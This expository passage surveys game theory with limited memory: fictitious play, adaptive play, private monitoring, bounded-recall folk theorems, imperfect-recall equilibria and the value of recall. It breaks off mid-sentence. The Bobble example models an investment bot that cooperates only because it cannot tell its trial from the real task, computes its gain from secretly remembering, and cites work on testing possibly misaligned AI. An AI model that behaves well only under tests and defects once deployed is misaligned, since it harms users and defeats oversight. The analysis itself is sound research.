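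A simple game shows how short memory can prevent coordination. Ada and Ben each get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't, so each copies whichever action the other has chosen more often in the last k days. Each tosses a coin on day 1 and whenever the count is tied. If k = 1, each copies the other's last move. If their choices differ on day 1, they then swap actions every day and their choices never match.

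A memory of three rounds can fail in the same way. Suppose Ada and Ben choose differently in each of the first three rounds. Ada's record of Ben is then the mirror image of his record of her. Three rounds cannot be tied, so the two records have opposite majorities and the players choose differently again. Their updated records are still mirror images, so they mismatch forever.

With unbounded recall, mirror-image records are tied after every second day. Both players then toss a coin, and half the time their choices match. A single match gives both records the same majority, and from then on they repeat it. The chance that they never match is therefore zero. In this example it is one half for k = 1, a quarter for k = 3 and about 3 per cent for k = 9. (An even k allows ties, so the outcome then depends on how the players break them.)

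A pair that never matches earns nothing, although either player could average 1/2 by tossing a coin every day. Sela and Herreiner show that a player with unbounded recall avoids this in two-action games, where her average payoff is almost surely at least the lowest average her opponent could force on her. But a long record doesn't lead players to the better equilibrium. If Ada and Ben both start with Low in the High–Low game, fictitious play keeps them at Low however much they remember.

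### A population that samples its recent past

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, replaces the fixed pair with a large population. In each round, randomly chosen players each play a best reply to a random sample of others' recent actions. They need no common knowledge and only a little rationality. If nobody makes mistakes, play in a coordination game almost surely settles on one pure equilibrium, which becomes the convention.

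Suppose the population plays the state-b game from the running example, with M = 10 and L = 11. One player takes Ada's part and one takes Ben's. The record covers the last thirty rounds, and each player samples ten choices from it made by people in the other part. Choosing A is worth 0. Choosing B is worth 1.6 on average if six of the ten sampled choices are B, but −0.5 if only five are. A player therefore chooses B only if the sample contains at least six Bs.

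The samples have to be small relative to the record. If everyone read the whole record, the population could get stuck as Ada and Ben did with their three-round memories. With two actions, a record three times as long as the sample is enough to prevent this. If play has not settled, every Ada might draw the same ten old choices for ten rounds and so give the same reply, and every Ben might do likewise. For example, the Adas might all play B and the Bens all play A. The next ten Adas might then sample only those As and switch to A, while the next ten Bens draw their old sample again and stay with A. Everyone has now played A for ten rounds, and if later players sample only those rounds, A fills the record. The record needs to hold thirty rounds because the old sample has to remain available for twenty more rounds. This sequence is unlikely at any given moment, but there are unlimited opportunities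 for it to occur.

Mistakes can then move the population from one convention to the other. Suppose everyone plays B, and five Bens choose A by mistake within thirty rounds. If the next Adas draw all five of these choices, A is their best reply, and their As can then lead the Bens to switch too. It takes at least five mistaken As to start this switch, and at least six mistaken Bs to start a switch from A to B.

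This difference of one mistake determines the long-run outcome. If players err 1 per cent of the time, the chance that the record of one part contains at least five mistakes is about 1 in 86,000, and the chance of at least six is about 1 in 2.1 million. The ratio between these chances grows without limit as mistakes become rarer, so the population spends nearly all its time at all-A. Young calls an equilibrium stochastically stable if its probability stays positive as mistakes become vanishingly rare. *The Evolution of Conventions* reports that in games with two players and two actions each, these are essentially the risk-dominant equilibria. In High–Low, where the better equilibrium is also risk-dominant, it takes four mistaken Highs to dislodge all-Low and seven mistaken Lows to dislodge all-High.

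The sample must also be large enough for the difference between the two actions to affect how many mistakes it takes to dislodge each convention. With samples of nine in the state-b game, five mistakes dislodge either convention, so neither has an advantage in the model. The same tie occurs for every odd sample size below 21.

These long-run predictions are a poor guide to how soon a change will come. With samples of 100 from a record of 300, it would take 48 mistaken As to dislodge all-B and 53 mistaken Bs to dislodge all-A, but each part's record is likely to contain only about three mistakes. The model still predicts the safe convention in the long run, but in practice a population that began at all-B would stay there. With a short record, a chance run of errors can end a good convention much more easily.

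Young's prediction also depends on how mistakes occur. In *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions*, Ille lets the mistake rate and the sample size vary with what a player would lose by choosing wrongly. The prediction still holds if the payoffs have a certain symmetry, or if only relative losses matter, but otherwise it may change.

### When players see different signals of the same events

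Suppose now that Ada and Ben are partners who each decide every day whether to work or shirk. These are their expected payoffs, Ada's first:

| | Ben works | Ben shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Ada works | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Ada shirks | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each player would shirk if they played only once. If they play indefinitely, they can keep each other working by threatening to shirk after bad results. They then have a coordination problem, because each wants to know whether the other is still cooperating or has started to punish.

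Neither player sees what the other did, only a result, which is good with probability 0.9 if both worked, 0.5 if one did and 0.3 if neither did. Suppose first that the result is public, so both always see the same one, and that each player values a payoff next round at 0.9 of the same payoff now. Then at least two strategies are equilibria if both players use them. Under grim trigger, they work until the first bad result and then shirk forever, which gives each an average payoff of about 1.05. Under a rule with one-round recall, they work after a good result and shirk after a bad one. If they start by working, this gives each about 1.61, more than grim trigger does, because they stop punishing as soon as a good result appears.

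Monitoring is private if each player sees a separate signal of the result. It is almost public if the signals nearly always agree, say with probability 0.99. Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, ask which equilibria survive when monitoring changes from public to almost public. Under the one-round rule, Ada is 99 per cent sure every morning that Ben saw the same signal as she did the day before, whatever happened earlier. She strictly preferred to follow the rule when she was certain, and a 1 per cent doubt is too small to change that.

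A rule that uses the last five signals requires all five to match, which happens with probability 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. The probability falls to about 0.37 for a hundred signals and below 0.01 for five hundred, and it approaches zero as the history grows without limit. For any fixed length of recall, sufficiently accurate signals can bring the probability that the players' records agree as close to one as desired, but for an unlimited record only perfectly accurate signals can do this.

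Old disagreements can matter, as they do under grim trigger. Suppose Ada sees a bad signal and starts to shirk, 99 per cent sure that Ben saw it too. She then sees one good signal after another. Good signals are more likely if Ben is still working (0.5) than if he is shirking as well (0.3), so each one makes her more confident that he missed the bad signal. After ten good signals she puts the probability that he is still working at about 59 per cent, and after fifteen at about 93 per cent. By then she would do better to go back to work before he notices anything, but grim trigger requires her to shirk forever, so it is no longer an equilibrium. With more accurate signals, it would take a longer run of good ones to change her mind, but grim trigger would still not be an equilibrium.

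In an earlier version of the paper, Mailath and Morris (2005) report that in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger fails however close the private signals are to public ones. Their general condition for an equilibrium to survive is that, after every history, each player must be nearly certain that the others are in the same phase of the strategy as she is. Bounded recall guarantees this once the signals are accurate enough.

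Their main negative result concerns separating strategies, in which an early signal can affect behaviour indefinitely. They show that no strict equilibrium in separating strategies with a finite number of states survives if the private signals are rich enough. Rich signals carry extra information about what the other player probably saw. For example, Ada might see not just that the result was bad, but whether it was plainly bad or borderline. Some sequence of such signals leaves a player in one phase while nearly certain that everyone else is in another.

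Mailath and Morris limit these claims in several ways. They deal only with strict equilibria, and they note earlier work in which players who randomise can approximate trigger strategies even with private signals. They ask whether a given strategy survives, not which payoffs the players could reach with another strategy designed for the new signals. They also know of a strategy that is neither separating nor limited to recent signals and that fails too, but they don't know whether all such strategies fail.

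Players can end a disagreement by forgetting old signals on a fixed schedule, but an occasional public signal can also end one. The gift-exchange model in Compte and Postlewaite's *Effecting Cooperation* (2009) gives each player two mental states, "normal" and "upset". Players make an effort when normal and none when upset, and a disappointing gift upsets them. If nothing ever calms them down, noise eventually leaves both upset for good. The public signal prevents this by returning them to normal together. If it comes in one round out of ten on average, a disagreement lasts about ten rounds. Players in this model don't have bounded recall, because one old gift can keep a player upset for a long time. Compte and Postlewaite also argue that the usual strategies for private signals don't describe people realistically. A couple who take turns cooking, with effort or without, have about a billion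 possible histories after a month, and nobody can have a separate plan for each.

### What players can achieve with recent signals

Short recall need not rule out most good outcomes. Under folk theorems, sufficiently patient players can support almost any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. Mailath and Olszewski (2008), in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, prove that this holds even with bounded recall when the players see each other's actions.

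In the partnership, remembering one round is enough to keep both players working. Each player works if both worked or both shirked in the previous round, and shirks otherwise. A player who shirks alone gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in the next, when both shirk. Both then return to work. Neither player can avoid the punishment alone, because working while the other shirks creates another mismatch and prolongs it.

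Other outcomes are harder to support because a player may be able to hide a past deviation when records are short. Suppose Ada and Ben, who remember only the last three rounds, take turns working, and both shirk for a while if one of them misses a turn. Mailath and Olszewski show that after certain sequences, a player who should still be shirking can work instead, making the remembered rounds look like the usual alternation and ending the punishment early. The other player can anticipate this, and the equilibrium unravels.

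One remedy is to set aside certain dates for announcements. At regular intervals, the players use their ordinary actions as a code for the phase that play should enter next, so they can forget everything before the announcement. With three or more players, the code takes 2n + 1 rounds, where n is the number of players, one for each possible next phase. The theorem limits the players' memory of past actions but assumes they know the date, because otherwise they could not tell an announcement from ordinary play. They don't need to know the date if each has enough different actions, or if there are only two players, a case that Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian had already proved.

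The theorem requires the set of payoffs above the players' guaranteed minimums to have a non-empty interior, which roughly means that their interests must not coincide or conflict completely. Its strategies achieve the desired payoffs only approximately, but they still work if the players' observations become private, as long as these remain accurate and highly correlated. Some of the strategies would fail if the players' errors were independent.

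In 2002, Mailath and Morris claimed that a certain strategy supported the folk theorem with bounded recall, but Hörner and Olszewski (2006) point out in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?* that the strategy does not have bounded recall. Mailath and Olszewski call the original proof "fundamentally flawed" and supply a new one. Their equilibria hold even if players have perfect memory, because no player would gain by using more of it while the others follow their bounded-recall strategies.

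Hörner and Olszewski prove a similar theorem for players who see only noisy public signals, but under stronger conditions. The signals must distinguish every combination of actions, which takes at least as many signals as there are combinations. The players also need a public source of random numbers, and with only two players, the theorem covers only payoffs better than those of some one-round equilibrium. In their proof, the length of memory grows without limit as the players become more patient, and Hörner and Olszewski don't know whether a fixed length would be enough.

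### A case where finite memory leaves nothing

Cole and Kocherlakota (2001), in *Finite Memory and Imperfect Monitoring*, study players who see noisy public signals and always act alike after the same signals. For some parameter values, players with a long enough finite memory can achieve everything that players with unlimited memory can, but for others no finite memory is long enough. Mailath and Olszewski describe the result as showing that the set of achievable payoffs collapses in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

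To see why, suppose that one worker now produces a good result with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5, and that results are public again. Grim trigger is still an equilibrium and still gives each player about 1.05. But if Ada and Ben use pure strategies, always act alike and remember only the last k results, they can never sustain any work.

Suppose two records differ only in their oldest result, and the players work after one and shirk after the other. By tomorrow they will have forgotten that result, so the benefit of a good result today over a bad one is the same in both cases. Working lowers Ada's payoff today by 1 in either case, but it raises the chance of a good result by 0.2 if Ben works and by 0.4 if he shirks. If the benefit is large enough to make her work when Ben works, it is also large enough to make her work when both are supposed to shirk. The players' choice therefore cannot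 depend on the oldest result, and they in effect use only k − 1 results. The same argument then applies to the next oldest result, and so on, much like the email game's induction on the number of messages. In the end the players ignore every result and always shirk.

This argument does not apply to grim trigger, because a good result during the punishment has no benefit. With the original probabilities, it does not apply to the one-round rule either, because working raises the chance of a good result by 0.4 if Ben works and by only 0.2 if he shirks.

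Hörner and Olszewski infer from their theorem that Cole and Kocherlakota's example must depend on the requirement that players act alike, on signals that reveal too little, or on both. The partnership has four combinations of actions but only two possible results, so it doesn't meet the theorem's condition on signals. A finite memory can therefore greatly reduce players' payoffs when they have only a crude signal and must act alike. Grim trigger is not a safe substitute if the signals are slightly private, because good signals would change Ada's mind even faster than before.

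### Evidence about others and agreement with them

These results differ because the players are unsure of different things. In Young's population, nobody knows what the next player will do, and every past choice is evidence, so a shorter record leaves less evidence to outweigh a chance run of mistakes. In the partnership with private signals, Ada and Ben know each other's strategies, so each is unsure only of which phase the other is in. If both ignore everything that happened more than k rounds ago, an older difference between their signals cannot lead them into different phases, and their beliefs about each other stay aligned.

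Players who share the same record of past play can still fail to coordinate. In the fictitious-play example, Ada and Ben see every round correctly, but with a three-round memory they can still miscoordinate forever, because neither takes into account that the other is also adjusting.

When private signals match 99 per cent of the time, lengthening the record from ten rounds to a hundred reduces the chance that Ada's and Ben's records are identical from about 90 per cent to 37 per cent. In the state-b game with adaptive play, the same increase in sample size raises the number of mistakes needed to dislodge all-B from 5 to 48.

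## A forgetful agent as a team of copies

A single agent can have the same trouble coordinating as Ada and Ben. If it cannot remember what it did earlier, it has to guess, much as Ada has to guess what Ben will do. Game theorists therefore often treat a player with imperfect recall as a team of "selves", one for each information set. The selves share the same payoffs but cannot talk to each other. *Imperfect-Recall Games* calls this the multiselves approach. Its main assumption is that a player choosing at one information set has no influence over what she does at the others.

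### A switch that Ada sets twice

Suppose Ada, working alone, sets a switch to left or right in the morning and again in the evening. Her payoff is 2 if she chooses left both times, 1 if she chooses right both times, and 0 otherwise. By evening she has forgotten her morning choice, but she can tell morning from evening. She therefore has two information sets, with one self at each.

These are the payoffs of the High–Low game, with a morning self and an evening self in place of Ada and Ben. Suppose Ada plans to choose right both times. The morning self expects the evening self to choose right, so switching to left would lower the payoff from 1 to 0. The evening self assumes that the morning self chose right and reaches the same conclusion. If each self reasons alone, neither has a reason to switch, even though Ada would get 2 by choosing left both times.

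The loss can be arbitrarily large. Even if the payoff from left–left were 1,000, neither self could gain by switching from right–right on its own. This may seem an odd mistake for a person, since Ada knows the whole game and could decide on left–left at breakfast. It is more natural for a computer program that improves its behaviour at one information set at a time, or for a team whose members each take the others' habits as given.

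### Three definitions of equilibrium

How demanding an equilibrium is depends on which changes of strategy a player may consider. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing her strategy, at however many information sets she likes. With only one player, a Nash equilibrium is just an optimal strategy. Right–right is not a Nash equilibrium of the switch game.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a player treats her present choice as evidence of what she does whenever she is in the same position. In an EDT equilibrium, no player can gain by changing what she does at one information set, assuming she makes the same change every time she is in it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), a player counts only what her present choice causes, so in a CDT equilibrium no player can gain by changing what she does on one visit to an information set while keeping to her plan on every other visit.

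Every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium, but neither converse holds. EDT and CDT equilibria differ only if a player is absentminded, meaning that she can visit the same information set twice in one play. Right–right in the switch game is therefore both an EDT and a CDT equilibrium. Nash and EDT equilibria are the same if each player has only one information set, because what she does there is her whole strategy.

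### When Ada cannot tell morning from evening

Suppose Ada also loses track of the time, so she doesn't know whether it is morning or evening when she faces the switch. She then has one information set, which she visits twice. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites a result that divides perfect recall into three independent requirements: players never forget what they did, they never forget what they knew, and past, present and future have an unambiguous meaning for them. Ada forgot only what she did in the first version of the game, but now she also fails the third requirement.

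She now has to choose left with the same probability q on both visits. Her expected payoff is

2q² + (1 − q)²,

which is 1 if she always chooses right and 2 if she always chooses left.

Suppose she plans always to choose right and considers switching to left. Under EDT, she assumes that if she chooses left now, she also chooses left on the other visit, so her payoff would rise from 1 to 2. Always-right is therefore not an EDT equilibrium. Under CDT, she assumes that switching changes only the present visit. The result would be left–right if it is morning and right–left if it is evening. Either way her payoff is 0, so she stays with right, and always-right is a CDT equilibrium.

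A third plan also passes the CDT test. If Ada chooses left one time in three, left and right are equally good on any single visit, because left is worth twice as much when it matches but is half as likely to match. This is the worst of all her possible plans:

| Probability of left | Expected payoff | CDT equilibrium? | EDT equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | Yes | No |
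| 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The debate over which kind of change a forgetful player should consider goes back to Piccione and Rubinstein's absentminded driver, who cannot tell one junction from another. When he considers leaving the motorway at one junction, he has to decide whether to assume he would also leave at the other. This choice of decision theory interacts with how he forms beliefs about where he is, and some combinations of the two lead him to accept bets that are sure to lose.

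Calculus shows why every EDT equilibrium is also a CDT equilibrium. The gain from choosing an action slightly more often on a single visit, summed over all visits, is the slope of the player's expected payoff in that direction. If the slope is positive, a small EDT change in the same direction also helps. A CDT equilibrium is thus a plan where no small change brings a first-order gain. Such plans include local maxima of the expected payoff, but also the local minimum at q = 1/3.

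*Imperfect-Recall Games* points out that this measure is reliable only for small changes. If a player who always chooses right starts choosing left with probability α, the payoff by this measure is 1 − 2α. At α = 1 this is −1, but the switch game never pays less than 0.

### Whether an equilibrium exists and how to find one

A lone player always has an optimal strategy, so Nash, EDT and CDT equilibria all exist. With several players, a Nash equilibrium may not exist, as in the penalty kick game, where the shooter forgets her first choice of side. But if she and the goalkeeper both pick sides at random, neither of her selves can gain by changing only its own choice, so these strategies form both an EDT and a CDT equilibrium.

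If the shooter could toss a single coin before the game and remember the result, she would aim left twice or right twice with equal probability, and a Nash equilibrium would exist. *Imperfect-Recall Games* rules this out because remembering the result is itself a form of memory.

EDT equilibria can also fail to exist when there are several players and at least one is absentminded. Lambert and colleagues (2019) proved that CDT equilibria always exist. CDT equilibria are also the easiest to compute. Deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists is hard in general. Finding an optimal strategy is NP-hard even for a single forgetful player, so no known method does this quickly in every case.

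Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested how much this matters in practice on 61 decision problems with forgetful agents. A commercial solver that guarantees the optimum finished only on tiny instances, while methods that look for CDT equilibria handled much larger ones. The fastest were regret matching methods, which give more weight to actions that would have done better so far. They were often orders of magnitude faster than projected gradient descent, a standard method that takes small steps in the direction of the slope, and the strategies they found were at least as good, and often better.

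However, these methods do not guarantee a good equilibrium. In the version of the switch game without a clock, a method that follows the slope ends at always-left if q starts above 1/3 and at always-right if it starts below. A program could therefore settle on half the available payoff, and no small change to q would improve it.

### Writing a note may not be enough

Right–right remains an EDT and a CDT equilibrium, though not an optimal one, even if Ada writes down her morning choice. She then has perfect recall, with one evening information set for each possible note. Suppose she plans to choose right in the morning and right in the evening whatever the note says. The morning self still gets 0 from switching to left. The evening self that would read "left" never has to act, so changing its choice alone gains nothing.

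This happens because *Imperfect-Recall Games* measures gains *ex ante*, or from before the game starts. Suppose Ada chooses left in the morning with probability 0.99 and right with probability 0.01, but always chooses left in the evening. If she has chosen right in the morning, she could gain 1 by choosing right again in the evening. Measured from the start, the gain is only 0.01, because she rarely chooses right in the morning. If she never did, the gain would be zero. *Imperfect-Recall Games* defends this measure for AI agents and teams, whose designers care about overall performance, but accepts that people may care more about their present selves.

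Berker and colleagues give an example in which memory makes the worst equilibrium worse. A forgetful lone player has only one EDT equilibrium, which is optimal and has a payoff of 1. With perfect recall, she also has a bad equilibrium, whose payoff can be close to zero. They rule out such equilibria with a stricter definition, called EDT-Nash. Roughly, a plan must still make sense at every information set the player could reach if she occasionally took each action by mistake. Under this definition, in the version with the note, an evening self who read "left" would choose left, so the morning self would too.

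Under this definition, perfect recall can never hurt a lone player, but partly improving her recall can, because splitting only some of her information sets may create a bad EDT-Nash equilibrium.

### What perfect recall is worth

Berker and colleagues define the value of recall as a player's payoff with perfect recall divided by her payoff without it, both under the same equilibrium concept. If there are several equilibria, the definition must also specify whether to compare the best or the worst. In one of their examples, a player can get 2/3 when she is forgetful and 3/2 with perfect recall, so the value of recall is 2.25. She could get 2 if she also saw a random event that the game hides from her, but that gain doesn't count because perfect recall restores only information she once had.

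For a lone player who plans optimally, recall helps only if she is absentminded or the game contains random events. The first version of the switch game has neither, so the value of recall is 1. Ada can get 2 with or without a memory if she chooses the right plan.

Absentmindedness hurts a player who has to act differently on different visits. Berker and colleagues give the example of Lenny, whose memory resets after every round. He gets 1 if he chooses left for the first half of the rounds and right for the second half, and 0 otherwise. In a game of four rounds, his best strategy is to toss a coin each round, which succeeds with probability 1/16. The value of recall is therefore 16, and with n rounds it is 2ⁿ.

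Their general bound uses a product with one factor for each visit, equal to the proportion of visits that require the same action as that visit. Lenny must go left on two of his four visits and right on the other two, so every factor is 1/2 and the product is (1/2)⁴. If he needed three lefts and then one right, the product would be (3/4)³ × 1/4, or about 0.105, and the value of recall would be its reciprocal, about 9.5. If every visit requires the same action, as in Ada's left–left outcome, the product is 1 and absentmindedness does not reduce the payoff.

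Random events matter because a player can forget what she saw. In one example, a player named Dory sees which of n equally likely actions chance has picked and has to choose the same action twice. She gets it right the first time but then forgets it and has to guess, so she succeeds with probability 1/n. With perfect recall she would always succeed, so the value of recall is n. In general, a measure of how many ways the random events can branch gives an upper bound on this part of the value. If a game has both problems, the value of recall is at most the product of the two bounds.

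These bounds assume optimal play. A poor EDT equilibrium adds a further loss, which has no limit in games like Ada's. The loss is limited in some games where extra contributions bring diminishing returns. Suppose each self picks items from a common pool, and each item adds less to the payoff the more items the other selves have picked. Even the worst EDT equilibrium then gives at least half of the optimal payoff. The selves may duplicate some of each other's work, but they don't ruin it the way a mismatch does in the switch game.

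Some earlier measures of how badly teams coordinate are special cases of the value of recall. In security games, a defender assigns guards to targets and an attacker then chooses where to strike. Jiang and colleagues (2013) studied the price of miscoordination, the loss when several defenders with the same interests control the guards separately. Such a team is equivalent to one defender who assigns the guards one by one and forgets each assignment. The largest possible ratio of coordinated to uncoordinated payoff is between 4/3 and about 1.58 if all targets are alike, but has no upper limit if they differ.

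Berker and colleagues prove that the value of recall is NP-hard to compute, even for one player. It is also NP-hard to choose which few information sets to split to gain the most from a small amount of extra memory.

### How perfect recall can hurt both players

A lone player who plans well can ignore a memory that she doesn't need. But a player who deals with others may be unable to convince them that she will ignore it. This is the problem in Berker and colleagues' game between Alice and Bobble, the investment bot that offers a free trial before it handles real money. With a small payoff of 0.01 for walking away, the possible outcomes are these:

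| What happens | Bobble's payoff | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks out at the start | 0 | 0.01 |
| Bobble cheats in the trial | 0 | 0.02 |
| Bobble cooperates in the trial, then takes the money | 3 | 0 |
| Bobble cooperates both times | 2 | 1 |

If Bobble cannot tell the trial from the real task, it has to cooperate with the same probability x in both. If Alice trusts it, its expected payoff is

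2x² + 3x(1 − x) = 3x − x²,

which is highest at x = 1. Cheating now and then would sometimes earn Bobble 3 instead of 2, but it would cost more by ending the game in the trial. Alice's expected payoff from trusting Bobble is x² + 0.02(1 − x), which exceeds 0.01 for every x, so she trusts it. Cooperation is the only equilibrium outcome under all three definitions, and it gives Bobble 2 and Alice 1.

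With perfect recall, Bobble would take the money after the trial, so Alice walks out at the start. Bobble's payoff falls from 2 to 0 and Alice's from 1 to 0.01.

By the same calculation, a forgetful Bobble always cooperates if stealing is worth no more than 4. If it is worth more, Bobble cheats some of the time, although Alice still does better to trust it than to walk out. Adding trials reduces the temptation, because Bobble is more likely to be in a trial when it considers cheating. With nine trials that it cannot tell from the real task, Bobble would cheat only if stealing were worth more than 20. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows more generally that someone who deploys a possibly misaligned AI can use such tests to detect bad behaviour before deployment and discourage it afterwards.

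### Forgetting can help or hinder cooperation

Bobble's forgetting helps only because Alice knows about it. Schlegel and Sun make this explicit by adding a pill to ordinary games. A player who takes it forgets certain things but remembers having taken it, and the other players see her take it. One of their applications is the sale of information, where a buyer doesn't want to pay before inspecting the information and a seller doesn't want to show it before being paid. If the buyer can commit to forgetting what he saw unless he buys it, he can inspect it first.

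Thomadsen and Bhardwaj (2011) argue in *Cooperation in games with forgetfulness* that forgetting can help or hurt firms. It can make punishing a firm that stops cooperating harder. But under some conditions it makes severe punishments credible, even ones that leave a firm with less than it could normally guarantee itself in a single round. Forgetting can also make cheating less effective. Bobble, for example, cannot limit cheating to the stage where it is beneficial. Forgetful firms can therefore cooperate in some situations where firms with perfect recall cannot.

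Bargaining shows a similar contrast. Schlegel and Sun suggest that players who forget past offers could agree sooner, because they could not build a reputation for stubbornness. But absentminded players, who lose track of which round they are in, may agree later. In the model of *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), players with perfect recall have only one subgame-perfect equilibrium (strategies that remain an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards), in which the proposer makes the offer it likes best and the other side accepts at once. Absentminded players also have this equilibrium, but they have others in which agreement is delayed.

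### Forgetful players and teams

A forgetful player resembles a team, and in zero-sum games, where one side wins whatever the other loses, the resemblance is exact. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that every zero-sum game between two teams corresponds to one between two players with imperfect recall, and vice versa.

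A team becomes one player when a coordinator replaces its members and acts for all of them. The coordinator has the members' information sets and receives the sum of their payoffs. When it acts for the second member, it has "forgotten" whatever only the first member saw. A forgetful player becomes a team when a different member takes over each of its information sets and the members divide its payoff equally.

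The coin that would have helped the penalty shooter corresponds to random choices that a team agrees on before the game. A team may be able to do this, or its members may have to randomise separately. Carminati and colleagues show the difference with a signalling game. Chance picks 0 or 1, and only the first team member sees the number. She then announces 0 or 1 to everyone. Her teammate and an opponent each guess the original number, and the team wins only if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong.

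If the team cannot agree on random choices, anything that helps the teammate also helps the opponent. The team can then win at most a quarter of the time, for an expected payoff of −1/2 if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. But if the two members toss a coin together beforehand, they can agree that the announcement will be true on heads and false on tails. The teammate then always knows the number, and the opponent learns nothing. The team wins half the time, which raises its expected payoff to 0.

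Carminati and colleagues allow teams to coordinate in this way, whereas *Imperfect-Recall Games* does not. They also assume that every player knows how many moves the game has had so far. This excludes absentmindedness, so their equivalence covers Ada's switch only when there is a clock.

Because of this equivalence, a game with forgetful players can be converted into one with perfect recall, which standard methods can solve. The new game can be exponentially larger than the original. A more compact version works well when each teammate knows little that the others don't, and in experiments it was then much faster than earlier methods.

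Unlike Ada and Ben in the email game, two selves of the same agent would share every loss, as the generals do in Morris and Shin's variant. Under the running example's numbers, they could therefore coordinate even with exact message counts. But both always choosing A would remain an equilibrium under both EDT and CDT, because neither self could gain by deviating alone.

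## What others can gain from an agent's limited memory

Separate agents can sometimes profit from what another agent forgets, but two selves of one agent cannot, because they share every loss. A partner may pretend to have lost count, and an outsider may block a message the players rely on. In a long relationship, an opponent may wait until old misconduct has dropped out of the record.

### A partner who secretly keeps count

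In the merged-counts equilibrium with T = 1, Ada cannot tell a count of 1 from a count of 2, and both players choose B from a count of 1 upwards. Suppose Ada has in fact kept an exact count and Ben doesn't know it. (The calculations here and in the next subsection are original derivations from the running example, not published results.)

Ada's count stops at exactly 1 if her first message fails, which has probability 0.01 in state b, or if Ben's confirmation fails, which has probability 0.0099. If she plays B, as the equilibrium requires, these two cases together contribute

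−11 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.0099 = −0.011

to her expected payoff. If she plays A, they contribute nothing, so secret recall is worth 0.011 to her per game in state b. It costs Ben much more. When his confirmation fails, he plays B alone and gets −11 instead of 10, which lowers his expected payoff by 21 × 0.0099, or about 0.21.

If Ben knows that Ada keeps count, the original induction applies again. As long as Ada chooses A in state a, both also choose A in state b, and her expected payoff in state b falls from 9.79 to 0. She therefore wants Ben to believe that she cannot count, so her word alone should not convince him. If keeping count privately reduces her payoff by less than 0.0044 per game (0.011 times the prior probability of state b), she will do it whenever he believes her. Losing count helps only if she can credibly commit to it, for example with a broken counter that Ben can inspect.

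However, as with the occasional lapses in Dulleck's model, a 5.2 per cent chance that Ada has really lost count is enough to make B the better choice for Ben. He would still do better by playing B if he were 90 per cent sure that she was deceiving him.

Ada is tempted to keep count secretly only if L exceeds 9.9. Exact counting prevents coordination under the same condition, so she is tempted whenever the players need her to lose count. Bobble, the investment bot that cannot tell its free trial from the real task, would gain much more from secret recall. If it secretly remembered the trial, it would get 3 instead of 2, and Alice would get 0 instead of 1.

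### An outsider who blocks one message

Now suppose Ada has really lost count, and an outsider can block one message without the players expecting it. With 17 and 18 merged and both cutoffs at 17, the damage in state b depends on which message the outsider blocks, assuming that all earlier messages arrive:

| Blocked message | Ada plays | Ben plays | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any message before Ada's 17th | A | A | 0, 0 |
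| Ada's 17th | B | A | −11, 0 |
| Any later message | B | B | 10, 10 |

Without the outsider's interference, each player would get 10 unless one of the first 33 messages failed by chance. If the outsider blocks Ada's 17th message, her count is 17 and Ben's is 16, so only she plays B. Players who always choose A get 0 in state b whatever the outsider does.

Blocking the last message would do the same harm if the machines stopped after 33 messages and both players counted perfectly, so this weakness does not come from Ada's poor counting. It affects any players who make a risky action depend on a message, including generals who use a single messenger.

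If the players expect interference, their best replies change. Suppose both know that the outsider blocks Ada's 17th message with a small probability. When Ben's count is 16, either his last message failed, in which case Ada is at 16 and plays A, or her 17th message failed, in which case she plays B. Once the probability of blocking exceeds about 0.11 per cent, the second case is likely enough that Ben prefers B at 16. Ada still does best to wait for 17, so there is an equilibrium in which Ben starts playing B at 16 and Ada starts at 17. Blocking her 17th message then does no harm, but an outsider who understood this would block Ben's 16th message instead.

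Ben cannot adjust in this way if T = 1, because at a count of 0 he thinks the state is almost certainly a. If both players know there is a 2 per cent chance of someone blocking Ada's first message, B is worth about −0.68 to her at the merged counts, so she plays A there, and by induction both players then choose A at every count. If Ada were more forgetful and couldn't tell any of her counts from 1 upwards apart, B would remain worth playing until the chance of blocking reached about 47 per cent.

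### Misconduct that drops out of the record

When players' interests conflict over many rounds, a short record can encourage regular misconduct. In the partnership between Ada and Ben, each gets 2 if both work, but if only one shirks, the shirker gets 3 and the other gets −1. Ben forgives Ada for shirking once, since it might be an accident, but stops working after she does it a second time. If he can see only the last k rounds, he works whenever Ada has shirked at most once in those rounds.

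Ada can then shirk in every kth round forever. Each time she shirks again, the last time she shirked is about to leave Ben's record, so he never sees two together.

| Length of Ben's record | Ada's average payoff | Ben's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 rounds | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 100 rounds | 2.01 | 1.97 |

A longer record reduces the loss but never eliminates it. The machine from the first section, with the states "clean", "warned" and "closed", does better with far less storage because it allows Ada only one free offence in total.

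Ada needs to understand Ben's rule to exploit it, but she does not need a better memory than his. She can follow the rule "shirk if I worked in each of the last k − 1 rounds", which requires her to remember one round fewer than he does.

### Why a longer memory may gain nothing

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, consider two players, Ada and Ben, who repeat the same game indefinitely. Ben has the shorter memory and uses a fixed strategy. The paper proves that for any strategy Ada bases on her longer memory, there is one using only the history Ben also remembers that produces the same average scores.

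To see why, call the recent history that both remember H₀ and the older history that only Ada remembers H₁. Ben's move depends only on H₀. Once H₀ is given, Ada's use of H₁ affects him no differently from a private random device, so one can replace her strategy by its average over the older histories:

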